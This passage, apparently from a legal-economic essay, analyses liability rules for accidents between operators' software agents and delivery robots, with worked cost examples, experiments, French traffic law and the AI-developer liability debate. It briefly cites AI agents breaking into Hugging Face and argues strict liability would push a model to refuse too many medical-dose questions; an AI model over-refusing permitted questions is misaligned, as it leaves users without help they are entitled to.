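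Plain strict liability reverses the roles. The buyer takes care because it pays for every accident. If damages cover the seller's full loss, the seller has no reason to spend 3 on checks, and the total cost is again 13. A seller that also loses customers' goodwill, and cannot prove how much, would still have some reason to be careful.

Adding the contributory negligence defence to strict liability gives the seller a reason to take care. A careless seller bears an expected loss of at least 10, while a careful one pays only the 3 for its care. The buyer knows that a careful seller will recover damages, so it faces an expected cost of 10 without care or 9 with it (3 for care and 6 in expected damages). Both therefore take care, and their combined expected cost is 12.

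Negligence also leads to a total cost of 12, but for a different reason. A careless buyer expects to pay at least 10 in damages, while a careful buyer pays only 3, for care. The seller expects the buyer to be careful, and so expects to bear any remaining loss itself. It therefore takes care too, which lowers its expected cost from 10 to 9.

| Rule | Buyer | Seller | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
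| No liability | Careless | Careful | 13 |
| Strict liability | Careful | Careless | 13 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence defence | Careful | Careful | 12 |
| Negligence, with or without the defence | Careful | Careful | 12 |
| Comparative fault | Careful | Careful | 12 |

The three fault rules in the last two rows differ only when both sides are careless, and in this example neither side stays careless. Shavell credits John Prather Brown with the first clear proof, in 1973, that negligence and strict liability with the defence both lead both sides to take the right care. The two rules divide the costs differently. Under negligence the seller's monthly cost is 9 and the buyer's is 3, while under strict liability with the defence the seller's is 3 and the buyer's is 9.

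### When both sides can lose

The delivery robots are different because a collision damages both of them. Suppose first that each operator would lose 50, so the total loss is still 100. The chances of a collision and the cost of care stay the same.

If the law makes each operator bear its own losses, neither takes care. The grocer's expected cost is lower without care whether the pharmacy is careless (7.5 rather than 8) or careful (5 rather than 6). The pharmacy's figures are identical. Each operator therefore has an expected cost of 7.5, although it would be only 6 if both took care.

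Each operator spends too little on care because it bears only half of the loss. By the condition above, it stops spending once another dollar of care would reduce its own share of the loss by one dollar, even though that dollar would reduce the total loss by two.

Strict liability does not improve the outcome in this case. The grocer pays the pharmacy's loss of 50 and the pharmacy pays the grocer's loss of 50, so each exchanges its own loss for an equal one. Both face the same choices as before, so neither takes care and the total stays at 15.

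Fault-based rules break the symmetry. Under these rules, a careless grocer facing a careful pharmacy bears its own loss and pays the pharmacy's, which costs it 10. The table gives the grocer's expected monthly cost in each situation.

| Grocer | Pharmacy | Losses lie where they fall, or each side strictly liable | Any rule that looks at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Careless | Careful | 5 | 10 |
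| Careful | Careless | 8 | 3 |
| Careless | Careless | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the last column, taking care is cheaper for both the grocer and the pharmacy, whatever the other does, so both take care and the total falls to 12. The column covers negligence (with or without the contributory negligence defence), comparative fault, and strict liability with the contributory negligence defence. The last rule belongs here because a careless operator loses its own claim and still has to pay the other side's.

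With the original repair bills of $8,000 and $2,000, the grocer has more to lose and takes care even without liability, while the pharmacy does not. If each is strictly liable for damage to the other's robot, the pharmacy faces the larger bill and takes care, while the grocer stops. The total is 13 in both cases. A fault rule again leads both to take care.

Leong (1989) and Arlen (1990) worked out the general theory of accidents in which both parties suffer losses. Dharmapala and Hoffmann summarise the result in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution* (2002): every negligence-based rule leads both parties to take the right care, as long as each can recover its own losses. They list several other conditions, including that suing costs nothing, courts make no mistakes and everyone can afford to pay.

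The condition about recovery matters for software agents because many of the harms they cause are pure economic loss. Two operators whose agents can cause each other only lost sales or staff time may therefore be in the column where losses lie where they fall, however carefully a court would have judged their conduct. In the example, neither operator then takes care, so the law unintentionally produces the most expensive outcome on the list.

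The grocer can have enough incentive to take care even if the pharmacy is not certain to recover its loss. A careless grocer facing a careful pharmacy bears 5 for its own robot and might have to pay another 5 for the pharmacy's, while care costs it 6. So the grocer will take care if it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than one in five. Occasional successful claims would be enough here, which is encouraging because many small losses between agents won't be worth a lawsuit.

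Court procedure can matter too. Jain (2023) finds in *On the Efficiency of Liability Rules When Both Victims and Injurers Suffer* that when both parties suffer losses, the result depends on whether there is one trial or two, and on whether courts treat two trials as independent. Hearing the grocer's and the pharmacy's claims together, with one set of findings about fault, would at least prevent two courts from disagreeing about the same collision.

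### Not knowing who will get hurt

Operators often cannot tell in advance which of them an accident will harm. Kim and Feldman (2005), in *Victim or Injurer*, study this uncertainty in a model where only one party suffers the loss. For example, a collision between two robots wrecks one at a cost of 100 and leaves the other intact. Each operator has its own opinion about which robot will be wrecked.

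Plain negligence can leave both operators careless when they hold incompatible opinions about whose robot will be wrecked. Under this rule, if both are careless, the one whose robot survives pays. Suppose each is at least 80% sure that its own robot will be the wreck. Each then sees at most a 20% chance of having to pay, so its expected bill if both are careless is at most 20% of 15, or 3. Care also costs 3, so neither gains by becoming careful while the other stays careless.

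The contributory negligence defence has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the loss with the owner of the wreck when both operators are careless. Two operators who each think they have at most a 20% chance of owning the wreck can therefore both stay careless. Overconfidence in one's own robot seems more common than excessive pessimism about it, which is a modest reason to avoid the defence between operators.

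Comparative fault has neither problem. Two equally careless operators would each pay half, an expected 7.5, whichever robot broke, so spending 3 on care is worthwhile no matter what they believe. Kim and Feldman prove more generally that both sides always take the right amount of care under two rules, one that divides the loss by degree of fault and one that divides it equally when both are at fault.

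An equal split that ignores conduct gives a much worse result. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, points out that under any fixed split neither side has the right incentive. In the example, each operator would pay half of 100 regardless of its conduct, so neither would take care and the total would be 15.

### When one agent sees the other's mistake

So far the operators have chosen at the same time. But agents often act in turn, and the second can see what the first has done. The seller's inventory agent receives the batch of orders before changing any records, so it has a chance to catch the buyer's mistake.

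Suppose the buyer was careless, and a check by the seller would cost 3 and lower the expected loss from 15 to 10. Under plain negligence, the seller skips the check because it expects the buyer to pay for the whole loss. If the buyer can raise a contributory negligence defence, the seller has to run the check to keep its claim.

But the defence fails to make both operators take care if the seller acts first. Suppose the seller's inventory agent announces that it accepts orders in any format without checking them. The buyer can see that the seller has been careless and so would recover nothing from the buyer, which leaves the buyer no reason to tidy up its own orders.

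English courts dealt with both versions of this problem long before autonomous agents existed. Friedman traces the contributory negligence defence to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, where the court worried that a person might ride into an obstruction and then blame whoever had left it there. In *Davies v. Mann*, in the mid-nineteenth century, a wagon ran over a donkey that its owner had carelessly left tethered on the highway, and the owner still recovered damages. The case gave rise to the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a defendant can be liable to a careless plaintiff if the defendant could still have avoided the accident.

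In theory these cases should rarely arise. Shavell's *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (1983) shows that liability rules produce the right behaviour if they lead the second party to act to take the right care when, and only when, the first has done so. The first party then cannot count on the second to make up for its carelessness, so it takes care.

Friedman replies that people are sometimes careless anyway. Fault rules often release one side from liability because the other was careless, which is when the first side's care would do the most good. This criticism seems strong for software agents, which make odd mistakes even when their operators have behaved sensibly. An agent that receives a garbled order can easily pause and ask for a new one, and a rule that gives its operator no reason to program it to do so would be foolish.

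The problem is milder when both operators can lose money. If the pharmacy's robot detects the grocer's robot speeding towards the corner, the pharmacy pays 3 if it takes care and expects to pay 7.5 if it does not, because the grocer's fault does not excuse the pharmacy from paying for its own fault.

### When one side's care makes the other's cheaper

In the standard model, the two sides affect each other only through the risk of an accident. Dharmapala and Hoffmann add the possibility that one side's care changes how burdensome it is for the other to take care. A driver who weaves between lanes makes a collision more likely and also makes it more tiring for nearby drivers to keep a safe distance.

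Agents that exchange data have this problem constantly. Suppose the seller could publish a precise description of the order format its agent accepts. Publishing would cost 2, lower the seller's expected loss by 1 and save the buyer 2 in checking, so it would be worth doing for the two together. Under negligence, however, the buyer will meet its standard of care whether or not the seller publishes, and the seller has no reason to count the buyer's savings, so it doesn't publish.

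Dharmapala and Hoffmann find that none of the usual rules solves this when only one side can lose. Adding a contributory negligence defence doesn't even produce a settled outcome:

- If the buyer is careful, the seller bears its own loss whatever it does, so it cuts corners.
- If the seller cuts corners, the buyer owes nothing and has no reason to be careful.
- If the buyer is careless, the seller becomes careful again, because a careful seller can then recover its loss.
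- If the seller is careful, the buyer has to be careful too, and the cycle starts over.

In their model, the only equilibrium has both sides taking care some of the time, unpredictably. They construct a rule that works, in which a harmed party must pay a careful injurer towards its cost of care, but they do not expect courts to adopt it. A seller that had lost its data would probably object to paying the careful operator whose agent caused the loss.

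Fault rules work when both operators could lose enough. Each then risks paying for the other's harm if it falls short of a standard of care, and a court can set that standard to account for how one operator's care affects the other's costs. If a bad order could also damage the buyer's systems, the court could find the seller negligent for not publishing its format, and the seller would publish it to avoid paying damages.

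### When courts get the standard wrong

All these results assume that courts know the right level of care and can see what each operator did. Friedman adds that the parties must be able to choose their care perfectly, predict the law and act rationally. Disputes between two software agents do not fit these assumptions.

Random court errors weaken the incentive to take care less than one might expect. Suppose that, in the example of the robots with equal losses under plain negligence, the court mistakes careful operators for careless ones as often as it does the reverse. If the pharmacy is careful, a careful grocer still expects to pay 6, because the times it wrongly pays and the times it wrongly collects offset each other on average. A careless grocer would expect to pay 10 if the court were always accurate, and 6 if the court were wrong 40% of the time. Below that error rate, care is still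 cheaper.

That tolerance depends partly on treating care as all or nothing. When operators can choose how careful to be, fear of a mistaken finding may push them to take too much care. A standard that always errs in the same direction is worse. Suppose courts require an extra precaution that costs each operator 2 and cuts the chance of a collision by only one percentage point. The precaution isn't worth its cost, but both operators would adopt it. If they do, each pays 5 for care and expects to lose 2, a total of 7. An operator that took only ordinary care would be negligent, so it would pay 3 and expect to bear the whole loss of 5, a total of 8. The combined total for both operators rises from 12 to 14, which is worse than having one side careless.

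Courts will also miss some precautions altogether. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. For an agent, it might be how thoroughly the operator's staff read its weekly logs. When only one side can suffer a loss, negligence gives the victim the right incentive to take these hidden precautions, because the victim bears the remaining loss. Strict liability with the contributory negligence defence puts that loss on the injurer, who then has the right incentive instead. The better rule therefore depends on whose hidden precautions matter more. When both sides can suffer a loss, each bears only part of the remaining loss under either rule, so both will probably skimp on precautions the court cannot see.

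Friedman proposes dropping the standard of care. A court would start with an equal split and adjust it according to how much each party's conduct raised the risk. If a driver's phone call doubled the chance of hitting a careful pedestrian, the pedestrian's share would fall from 50% to 25% and the driver would bear 75%. In the robot example, the grocer's carelessness raises the chance of a collision from 6% to 10%, so the careful pharmacy's share would fall to 30%. The pharmacy's expected loss would be 30% of 10, or 3, the same as if the grocer had been careful. The grocer would pay for all the extra risk. It would bear 7 if careless and 6 if careful, so it would prefer to be careful.

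This rule spares the court from deciding what a reasonable operator would do, but the court has to estimate how likely the accident would have been if the grocer had behaved differently. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026), a theoretical paper on losses that pass along a chain of parties, objects to a similar feature in other rules, arguing that a workable rule should depend on actual losses because nobody can verify what would have happened otherwise. Negligence also has this problem, because a court must estimate what a precaution would have prevented to decide whether it was worth its cost.

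The two sides may also disagree honestly about how dangerous an agent is. *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree* finds that negligence is the best rule if injurers always rate the probability of harm higher than victims do, and that strict liability with damages larger than the loss is best if they rate it lower. An operator that has watched its agent behave well for months will often trust it more than a stranger does. Where each operator trusts its own agent and distrusts the other's, this argument suggests making each strictly liable to the other, with damages large enough that the payments do not cancel out.

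### What people do in experiments

Researchers have tested some of these predictions in experiments where participants could lose money they had been given. *Learning Liability Rules* (Wittman, Friedman and colleagues, 1997) compared three rules: negligence with the contributory negligence defence, comparative fault, and no-fault, under which conduct does not affect who pays. No-fault led to too little care, as in the first payoff column of the robot table. Participants reached the right level of care faster and more reliably under comparative fault than under negligence with the contributory negligence defence.

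The theory above doesn't predict that difference in speed, since both rules have the same equilibrium. A plausible reason is that comparative fault rewards partial improvement. A person who moves halfway to the standard pays a smaller share, but gets no such reduction under the contributory negligence defence because they still count as careless. Speed matters for autonomous agents because their operators will be learning what courts expect while the technology keeps changing.

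Two other experiments are informative about liability in general, but less so about the two-operator case. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants playing a firm could invest in preventing accidents that would harm others, who could not prevent them. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more safety than no liability.

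*Law and Norms* finds that participants weighed their own gains against the uncompensated losses they caused others. A liability rule made them give those losses more weight, even when it was too weak to deter a purely selfish person. There was some evidence that strict liability had the larger effect. If companies behave the same way, the calculations above understate the effect of even weak rules. The finding may apply less well to an operator who never sees the other side and has left the dealings to software.

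Experiments on liability are rare. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* lists only a handful, and Kornhauser and Schotter's 1992 study is one of the few on accidents that both sides can prevent. Undergraduates choosing numbers in a laboratory are very different from companies configuring agents, so these results are much better evidence for the direction of the effects the theory predicts than for their size.

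### How much each side runs its agent

Fault rules can make both operators careful and still leave them running their agents too much, because courts do not consider activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does. A court will judge whether a grocer's robot was going too fast at a corner, but it will not ask whether the grocer needed to send the robot out that day, a question it would struggle to answer.

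Suppose the pharmacy is already running its robot carefully, and the grocer is considering running its own for another month. That month would cost the grocer 3 in care and add 3 to each operator's expected loss, for a total cost of 9. Under negligence, the grocer bears only 6 of this, because a careful grocer is not liable for damage to the pharmacy's robot. It will run its robot whenever the benefit exceeds 6, so it will do so for a month worth 7, leaving the two operators 2 worse off combined.

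Strict liability with the contributory negligence defence does not help. The grocer pays the pharmacy's 3 and gets its own 3 back, so its cost is still 6.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, proves that no liability rule can fix this if it depends only on the loss and on how careful each side was. He assumes that just one side suffers the loss. Let *a* be how much the injurer does, *b* how much the victim does, and *ℓ* the expected loss for each unit of both when everyone is careful. The expected loss is then *abℓ*, and a liability rule makes the injurer pay some part of it, *abq*. The proof has three steps:

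1. The injurer will choose the right *a* only if each extra unit costs it the full added loss, which requires *q* = *ℓ*.
2. The victim bears whatever the injurer does not pay, *ab*(*ℓ* − *q*). It will choose the right *b* only if it also faces the full added loss, which requires *q* = 0.
3. As long as *ℓ* is positive, *q* cannot be both.

The same reasoning applies when both operators suffer losses. For both to choose the right level of activity, each would have to bear the whole loss, but a payment from one to the other only shifts the loss between them. Some money therefore has to come from or go to a third party, for example through a tax on running agents.

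When only one side suffers a loss, a legislature can at least choose whose activity to restrain. Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence restrains the injurer's activity, and negligence restrains the victim's. When both sides are businesses that profit from running agents, there is often no good reason to restrain one rather than the other, although there may be when the victim is a pedestrian.

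The same problem arises with any other choice that the standard of care leaves out, such as which car to buy. A heavier car is more likely to hurt somebody else in a collision, yet liability rules did not stop drivers from buying light trucks, a class that includes pickups and sport utility vehicles. In White's 2004 study of American crashes, as reported by Kim and Feldman, the chance of a death in a car was 38% lower if the other vehicle was also a car and not a light truck. White estimated that replacing a million light trucks with cars would save between 34 and 93 lives a year.

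In Kim and Feldman's own model, extra size only shifts the damage onto the other party. Both sides buy it anyway, and together they waste an amount equal to half the expected accident loss. In the robot example, they would spend 3 a month on heavier robots, which would raise the total from 12 back to 15, the same as if neither operator had taken any care. A software agent could also be built to shift damage onto the other party, for instance by abandoning a transaction at the first sign of trouble and leaving the other side with half-processed orders.

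Courts could treat such designs as careless if they recognised them. Kim and Feldman's other remedy is strict liability with a comparative fault defence. A careful operator whose robot crushes another careful operator's robot would then have to pay for the damage, so operators would not profit from building heavier robots.

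## Why bystanders may need a different rule

The law can more easily control how much two operators run their agents when the loss falls on a bystander, such as a pedestrian, who can do little to prevent it. It can mostly ignore her incentives and make the two operators bear her whole loss between them.

### What operators leave out under negligence

The figures from the two-operator example, in hundreds of dollars a month, still apply. Care costs each operator 3, and the chance of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 10% if one does and 6% if both do. An accident still causes a loss of 100, but the pedestrian now bears all of it. Suppose the grocer and the pharmacy together gain 10 a month from running both robots past the blind corner.

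1. If both operators take care, they spend 6 and the pedestrian's expected loss is 6, so the month costs 12 in total. With less care it would cost 13 or 15.
2. The month is worth only 10, so the robots should not go past that corner.
3. Under negligence, both operators take care, because a careless one would have to pay the pedestrian. Careful operators owe her nothing. The month costs them 6 and leaves them 4 better off.
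4. They therefore run the robots. The pedestrian expects to lose 6, and the three parties together are 2 worse off than if the robots had stayed away.

Under strict liability, the operators pay 6 for care and 6 for the pedestrian's expected loss. This total of 12 exceeds their gain of 10, so however they divide the gain, at least one of them loses money and pulls out. The robots could still operate under strict liability if the month were worth 13, because the operators could pay for care, compensate her in full and have 1 left.

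Shavell made the general argument in 1980, using drivers and pedestrians as his example. Careful drivers who never pay for the injuries they cause will drive even when they have little reason to. Similarly, a careful taxi firm that doesn't pay for injured pedestrians leaves that cost out of its fares, so the fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected cost of the injuries, which reduces demand. It would raise the grocer's delivery charge in the same way.

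Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never notice. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. The firm might replace the crane if it had to pay for every accident, but not if a victim had to prove that a careful firm would have bought a new one. An operator deciding whether to pay for a more reliable model faces much the same choice.

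The pedestrian can also reduce the risk by looking where she is going or walking less. A contributory negligence defence would give her a financial reason to look, but not to walk less. The law can restrain only one side's activity, and here it seems easy to choose the grocer's. Few people would walk more because a grocer would compensate them for an injury, and money does not make up for all of the harm.

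### Fault between the operators

Strict liability towards the pedestrian doesn't determine how the operators share the bill. An equal split would be simple, but it would give neither operator enough incentive to take care. If the grocer takes care while the pharmacy does not, the expected bill falls from 15 to 10. The grocer saves 2.5, half of the reduction, but its care costs 3. If the pharmacy is already careful, the grocer saves only 2. Neither operator therefore takes care, and the expected bill stays at 15.

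Now suppose that a careless operator pays the whole bill if the other was careful, and that the two split it equally in all other cases. If the pharmacy is careful, a careless grocer expects to pay 10, while a careful one expects to pay 6, made up of 3 for care and 3 for half the bill. If the pharmacy is careless, a careless grocer expects to pay 7.5, while a careful one pays only the 3 for care. Being careful is cheaper in both cases, so both operators take care.

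The table adds a month worth 14, which should go ahead because it costs careful operators and the pedestrian only 12.

| Rule | Do operators take care? | Operators' combined cost | Month worth 10 | Month worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Negligence | Yes | 6 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Strict liability, bill split equally | No | 15 | Stops | Stops |
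| Strict liability, bill shared by fault | Yes | 12 | Stops | Goes ahead |

Only the last rule stops the bad month and allows the good one. It makes the operators strictly liable to the bystander, but lets them share the paid claim between themselves according to fault. Lawyers call this sharing contribution. The treaty on damage from space objects has the same two-part design. Similarly, tanker owners pay for oil spills even when they are not at fault, while the owners of colliding ships divide their own losses by fault.

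The pedestrian should also be able to collect the whole $10,000 from whichever operator she chooses to sue, a rule known as joint and several liability. She saw two robots collide and cannot tell which was going too fast, but the operators have the records and can argue about them afterwards. If the pharmacy pays and the grocer alone was careless, the pharmacy recovers the full $10,000 from the grocer. If neither was careless, it recovers $5,000. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, supports joint and several liability when several people or companies control one agent. The case for it seems at least as good when two operators each control their own agent.

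The combination has a weakness when one operator can act alone. Suppose the pharmacy is already running its robot carefully and the grocer is considering another month. That month would cost the grocer 3 in care and add 6 to the pedestrian's expected loss, for a full cost of 9. Under negligence the grocer would bear only the 3 in care. Under strict liability with an equal split between careful operators, it would also bear half the added loss, for a total of 6, which is still too little. For the grocer to bear the full 9, each operator would have to pay the full 6 in added loss, with half of their combined payment going to a recipient other than the pedestrian, such as a public fund.

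### The French traffic law

France has applied a similar division to road accidents since 1985, under a statute known as the *loi Badinter*. A pedestrian, cyclist or passenger injured in an accident involving a motor vehicle can recover damages without proving that any driver was careless. Her own carelessness does not reduce her damages for the injury unless it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose their claims only if they deliberately sought the harm.

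Drivers get less protection. A driver can also claim without proving the other driver's fault, but a court can reduce or refuse the damages if the claimant drove badly. When several drivers are liable to a pedestrian, they split the damages according to fault, or equally if none was at fault.

If the same rules covered robots, the woman with the broken wrist would recover in full even if she had been looking at her phone. The pharmacy would recover less for its dented robot if the robot had been going too fast.

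Under the French rule between drivers, a careful driver can recover from another careful driver, so it is not a negligence rule. This difference probably has little effect on how carefully people drive, since a careless driver still puts their own claim at risk. It mainly changes who bears the losses that occur despite due care.

More importantly, the pedestrian's special protection covers only bodily injury. If her property is damaged, her own fault counts against her as a driver's would. Agents mostly harm data and finances, so a literal copy of the French law would give few of their victims its strongest protection.

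Shavell favours a similar distinction for the United States. He would make drivers strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists but does not propose the same for collisions between drivers.

### Risks that run one way

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) gives a reason to compensate the pedestrian even if doing so would change nobody's behaviour. Fletcher distinguishes risks that people impose on each other from risks that only one side imposes. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a careful pilot should owe nothing for a collision. But a house does not endanger the aircraft flying over it, so if the aircraft crashes into the house, the aircraft's owner should pay, however careful the pilot was.

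Fletcher's underlying principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. People must accept the ordinary risks they all create, but anyone who creates more risk than that owes compensation when the extra risk causes harm. A careless driver owes damages to other drivers because careless driving creates more risk than drivers normally impose on each other. Fletcher adds that strict liability for mutual risks merely replaces the risk of losing one's own property with the risk of paying for someone else's. Under strict liability, for example, the two robot operators swapped one loss of 50 for another.

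Fletcher's distinction depends on what other people nearby are doing. In a famous English case, a reservoir owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in a district full of mills, dams and reservoirs. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent imposes a one-way risk if hardly any other business runs an agent, but the risk becomes mutual as agents spread. Yet it would be odd if a shopkeeper without an agent lost protection because the neighbours had bought them. Fletcher saw this difficulty, and asked whether everyone has to take part in crop dusting for its risks to be mutual, or just half the community.

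Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's theory does not work. If the wrong is taking more than one's share of risk, she says, people should pay for the risk whether or not anyone gets hurt. The neighbour who brings home a wildcat would owe money from the first day. Yet a risk that nobody notices and that never injures anyone does not seem to do any harm.

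She also doubts that anyone could make the comparison. The owner of a pit bull might live next to someone who keeps only goldfish but has a tractor that could roll and a pond that could flood. A court would have to add up everything each neighbour does. It would also have to decide which risks are of the same kind, and she finds no principled way to do that. Fletcher himself had asked whether a car and a bicycle create risks of the same kind.

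These are serious objections to a general theory of accident law, but they weaken the pedestrian's claim less, because she poses almost no danger to the robots however the risks are counted. The comparison becomes hard when both sides run very different numbers of agents, such as a national retailer with thousands and a shop with one. Slavny's *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* would replace Fletcher's test with two considerations: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both favour the pedestrian, who could not easily avoid the robots and gained nothing from them.

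Fletcher's version of fairness would not always entitle her to compensation. He excuses people who could not have known that they were creating a danger. In one of his cases, a man honked his horn in fog to warn a tug away from the shore, but the captain mistook the honking for a signal he was expecting and steered towards it. An operator whose agent did something bizarre might claim the same excuse. The answer would probably be that anyone who runs an agent knows it may do something unexpected, just as anyone who uses explosives knows about flying rock.

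*Just Strict Liability* makes a different fairness argument, which would not separate bystanders from operators. It holds that people owe each other human attention, and that someone who delegates this to something incapable of it, such as dynamite or a driverless car, should pay for the resulting injuries even if the choice was reasonable. On that view, the pharmacy has the same complaint against the grocer as the pedestrian does, though the pharmacy's seems weaker because it also uses a robot in place of a person.

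### Can negligence reach the decision to run an agent?

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, finds in an economic model that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how far people exchange risks, which is Fletcher's idea, and partly on how much of an activity's benefit goes to others. In the current debate about AI, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about how much those outside benefits matter, and about whether negligence law can control an activity at all.

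Weil wants strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them with people who blast dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. He makes the activity-level argument in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and rejects. In a negligence case, the court looks for a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil thinks there will often be none, because some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". The only way to avoid the harm would then have been not to run the system, and he believes a court cannot find a developer negligent for deciding to run it.

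Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk is naturally described as careless. Courts have also found that some things should not be done at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead claimed in each case that they took reasonable precautions.

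He concedes that negligence does not cover some risky choices. A truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that negligent. He thinks AI is different because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving but does not accept the release of a dangerous AI system in the same way.

This reply is persuasive about developers, but most operators resemble the truck driver more closely. A court is unlikely to find a careful grocer negligent because a month of operation cost 12 and was worth only 10. So the activity-level argument still applies to operators even if Ramakrishnan is right about developers.

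His other objection is that strict liability makes people pay for all the harm they cause even when others receive some of the benefit. Suppose the robots also reduce van traffic, which is worth 4 a month to the neighbours, who pay nothing for it. A month of operation is now worth 14 in total and costs 12, so the operators should run the robots. Under strict liability they still stop, because they compare only their own benefit of 10 with the cost of 12. Under negligence they continue, which is the right result, but only because the rule's two errors happen to offset each other.

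Shavell and Weil (2024, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*) would both keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. A subsidy of 4 would fix the problem in the example. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for a general-purpose model, because its developer decides much more than whether to release it. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would make its model refuse too many questions, and a general subsidy would not change that. Only a separate subsidy for each useful kind of answer would help, and no government is likely to run such a scheme.

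That argument is good for a model that can do thousands of different things, but much weaker for a grocer's robot, since most of the benefit goes to the grocer and to customers who pay for delivery. Strict liability for harm to bystanders therefore seems easier to justify for operators than for developers, although most of the debate has been about developers.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, but neither group fits the category well. An activity qualifies only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is uncommon. Courts have treated irrigating crops, operating a dam and displaying fireworks as common. Shavell wants to drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which he found in no other country, because a dangerous activity does more harm when more people do it.

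Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, and notes that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. Operators, by contrast, are users, but running an agent could become as common as driving, to which courts generally apply negligence. Strict liability for operators would therefore probably need a statute.

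OpenAI was using its own advanced model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the rules about sellers and common activities would not be much of an obstacle in that case. But the requirement of physical harm probably would be, since Hugging Face's loss was mostly the cost of cleaning up.

### Who counts as a bystander

A statute would have to say whom it protects. The pedestrian was not running an agent and could do little to prevent the harm, but many victims will meet only one of those conditions. One workable approach is to let any victim who was not running an agent claim under strict liability, and to allow a defence that reduces damages when the victim skipped an easy precaution. A court would then not have to treat a well-defended company as an operator just because it could have prevented the harm.

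To apply the first condition, a court could ask whether the harm would have been the same if the victim's agent had been switched off or had not existed. Suppose the pharmacy's robot is parked outside the shop, switched off, when the grocer's robot runs into it. A parked bicycle would have suffered the same dent, so the pharmacy is a bystander. Fletcher's test is less clear here because the grocer's robot created the only risk at that moment, but over a year the two robots may endanger each other equally.

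An agent can also be idle only temporarily. Suppose the second wholesaler's inventory agent is paused overnight, receives the garbled orders, and overwrites the records when it restarts in the morning. The wholesaler is then a participant, because its agent's actions contributed to the harm. French courts have faced similar disputes about timing, for instance over whether a motorcyclist who is thrown onto the road and then run over is still a driver.

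A website that never invited agents is a bystander under this test, even if it has the means to keep them out. Suppose a travel company's agents check a small hotel's prices so often that the hotel's booking page crashes. The hotel ran no agent and created no risk for the travel company. It could perhaps have limited the number of requests from each visitor, which often costs little, and a court could reduce its damages if it had not. But courts should be careful not to expect too much, because requiring every small hotel to buy elaborate protection would shift part of the cost of the travel company's agents onto businesses that never wanted them.

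The harmed operator's customers are harder to classify because they chose to deal with it. Some of the second wholesaler's customers paid for goods that did not exist, and they arguably accepted the risk by picking a wholesaler that used an agent. Shavell's 1980 paper has a useful comparison with restaurants. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants have a reason to be clean even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than the rest. Customers rarely know how good a wholesaler's backups are, so their choices give wholesalers little reason to be careful.

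The customers should therefore count as bystanders in relation to both wholesalers. They could claim from either one, and the wholesalers would then split the damages according to fault. The second wholesaler would be both a defendant against its customers and a claimant against its rival, like a driver who is sued by a passenger and sues the other driver. But being a bystander would not by itself make a purely financial loss recoverable, so a legislature would have to decide separately which of those losses to include.

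Hugging Face would also be a bystander under this test. It used agents to analyse the attack, but the break-in would have happened without them. OpenAI would pay even if it had been careful, but a court could reduce the damages if it found that Hugging Face's thin weekend cover was careless and had made the harm worse. The owners of the five opened datasets would be bystanders too, and little they could have done would justify a reduction.

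The most awkward case is the security company whose scanner let the Claude model in. A routine scanner that follows a fixed procedure is probably not an agent. A newer scanner that chose on its own which packages to open would be an agent, and the company would then have to prove that Anthropic was careless to recover damages for the same break-in. A legislature could avoid that result by not counting agents that a victim runs only for defence, but operators would then have a reason to describe many of their agents as defensive.

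## How maritime law divides the loss when ships collide

If operators can recover from each other only for carelessness, courts still need a way to divide the loss when both were careless. Shipowners have had this problem for centuries, and most seafaring countries now solve it by following the Brussels Collision Convention, which 24 states signed in September 1910 and which is still in force.

### The rules of 1910

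The main rules take up three short articles of the treaty, whose English text is in Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910):

- Under Article 2, each side bears its own loss if the collision was accidental or if its cause remains in doubt.
- Under Article 3, a ship that was solely at fault pays for the damage.
- Under Article 4, ships that share the fault are liable in proportion to their degrees of fault. They are liable equally if their faults were equal or if the court cannot establish the degrees.

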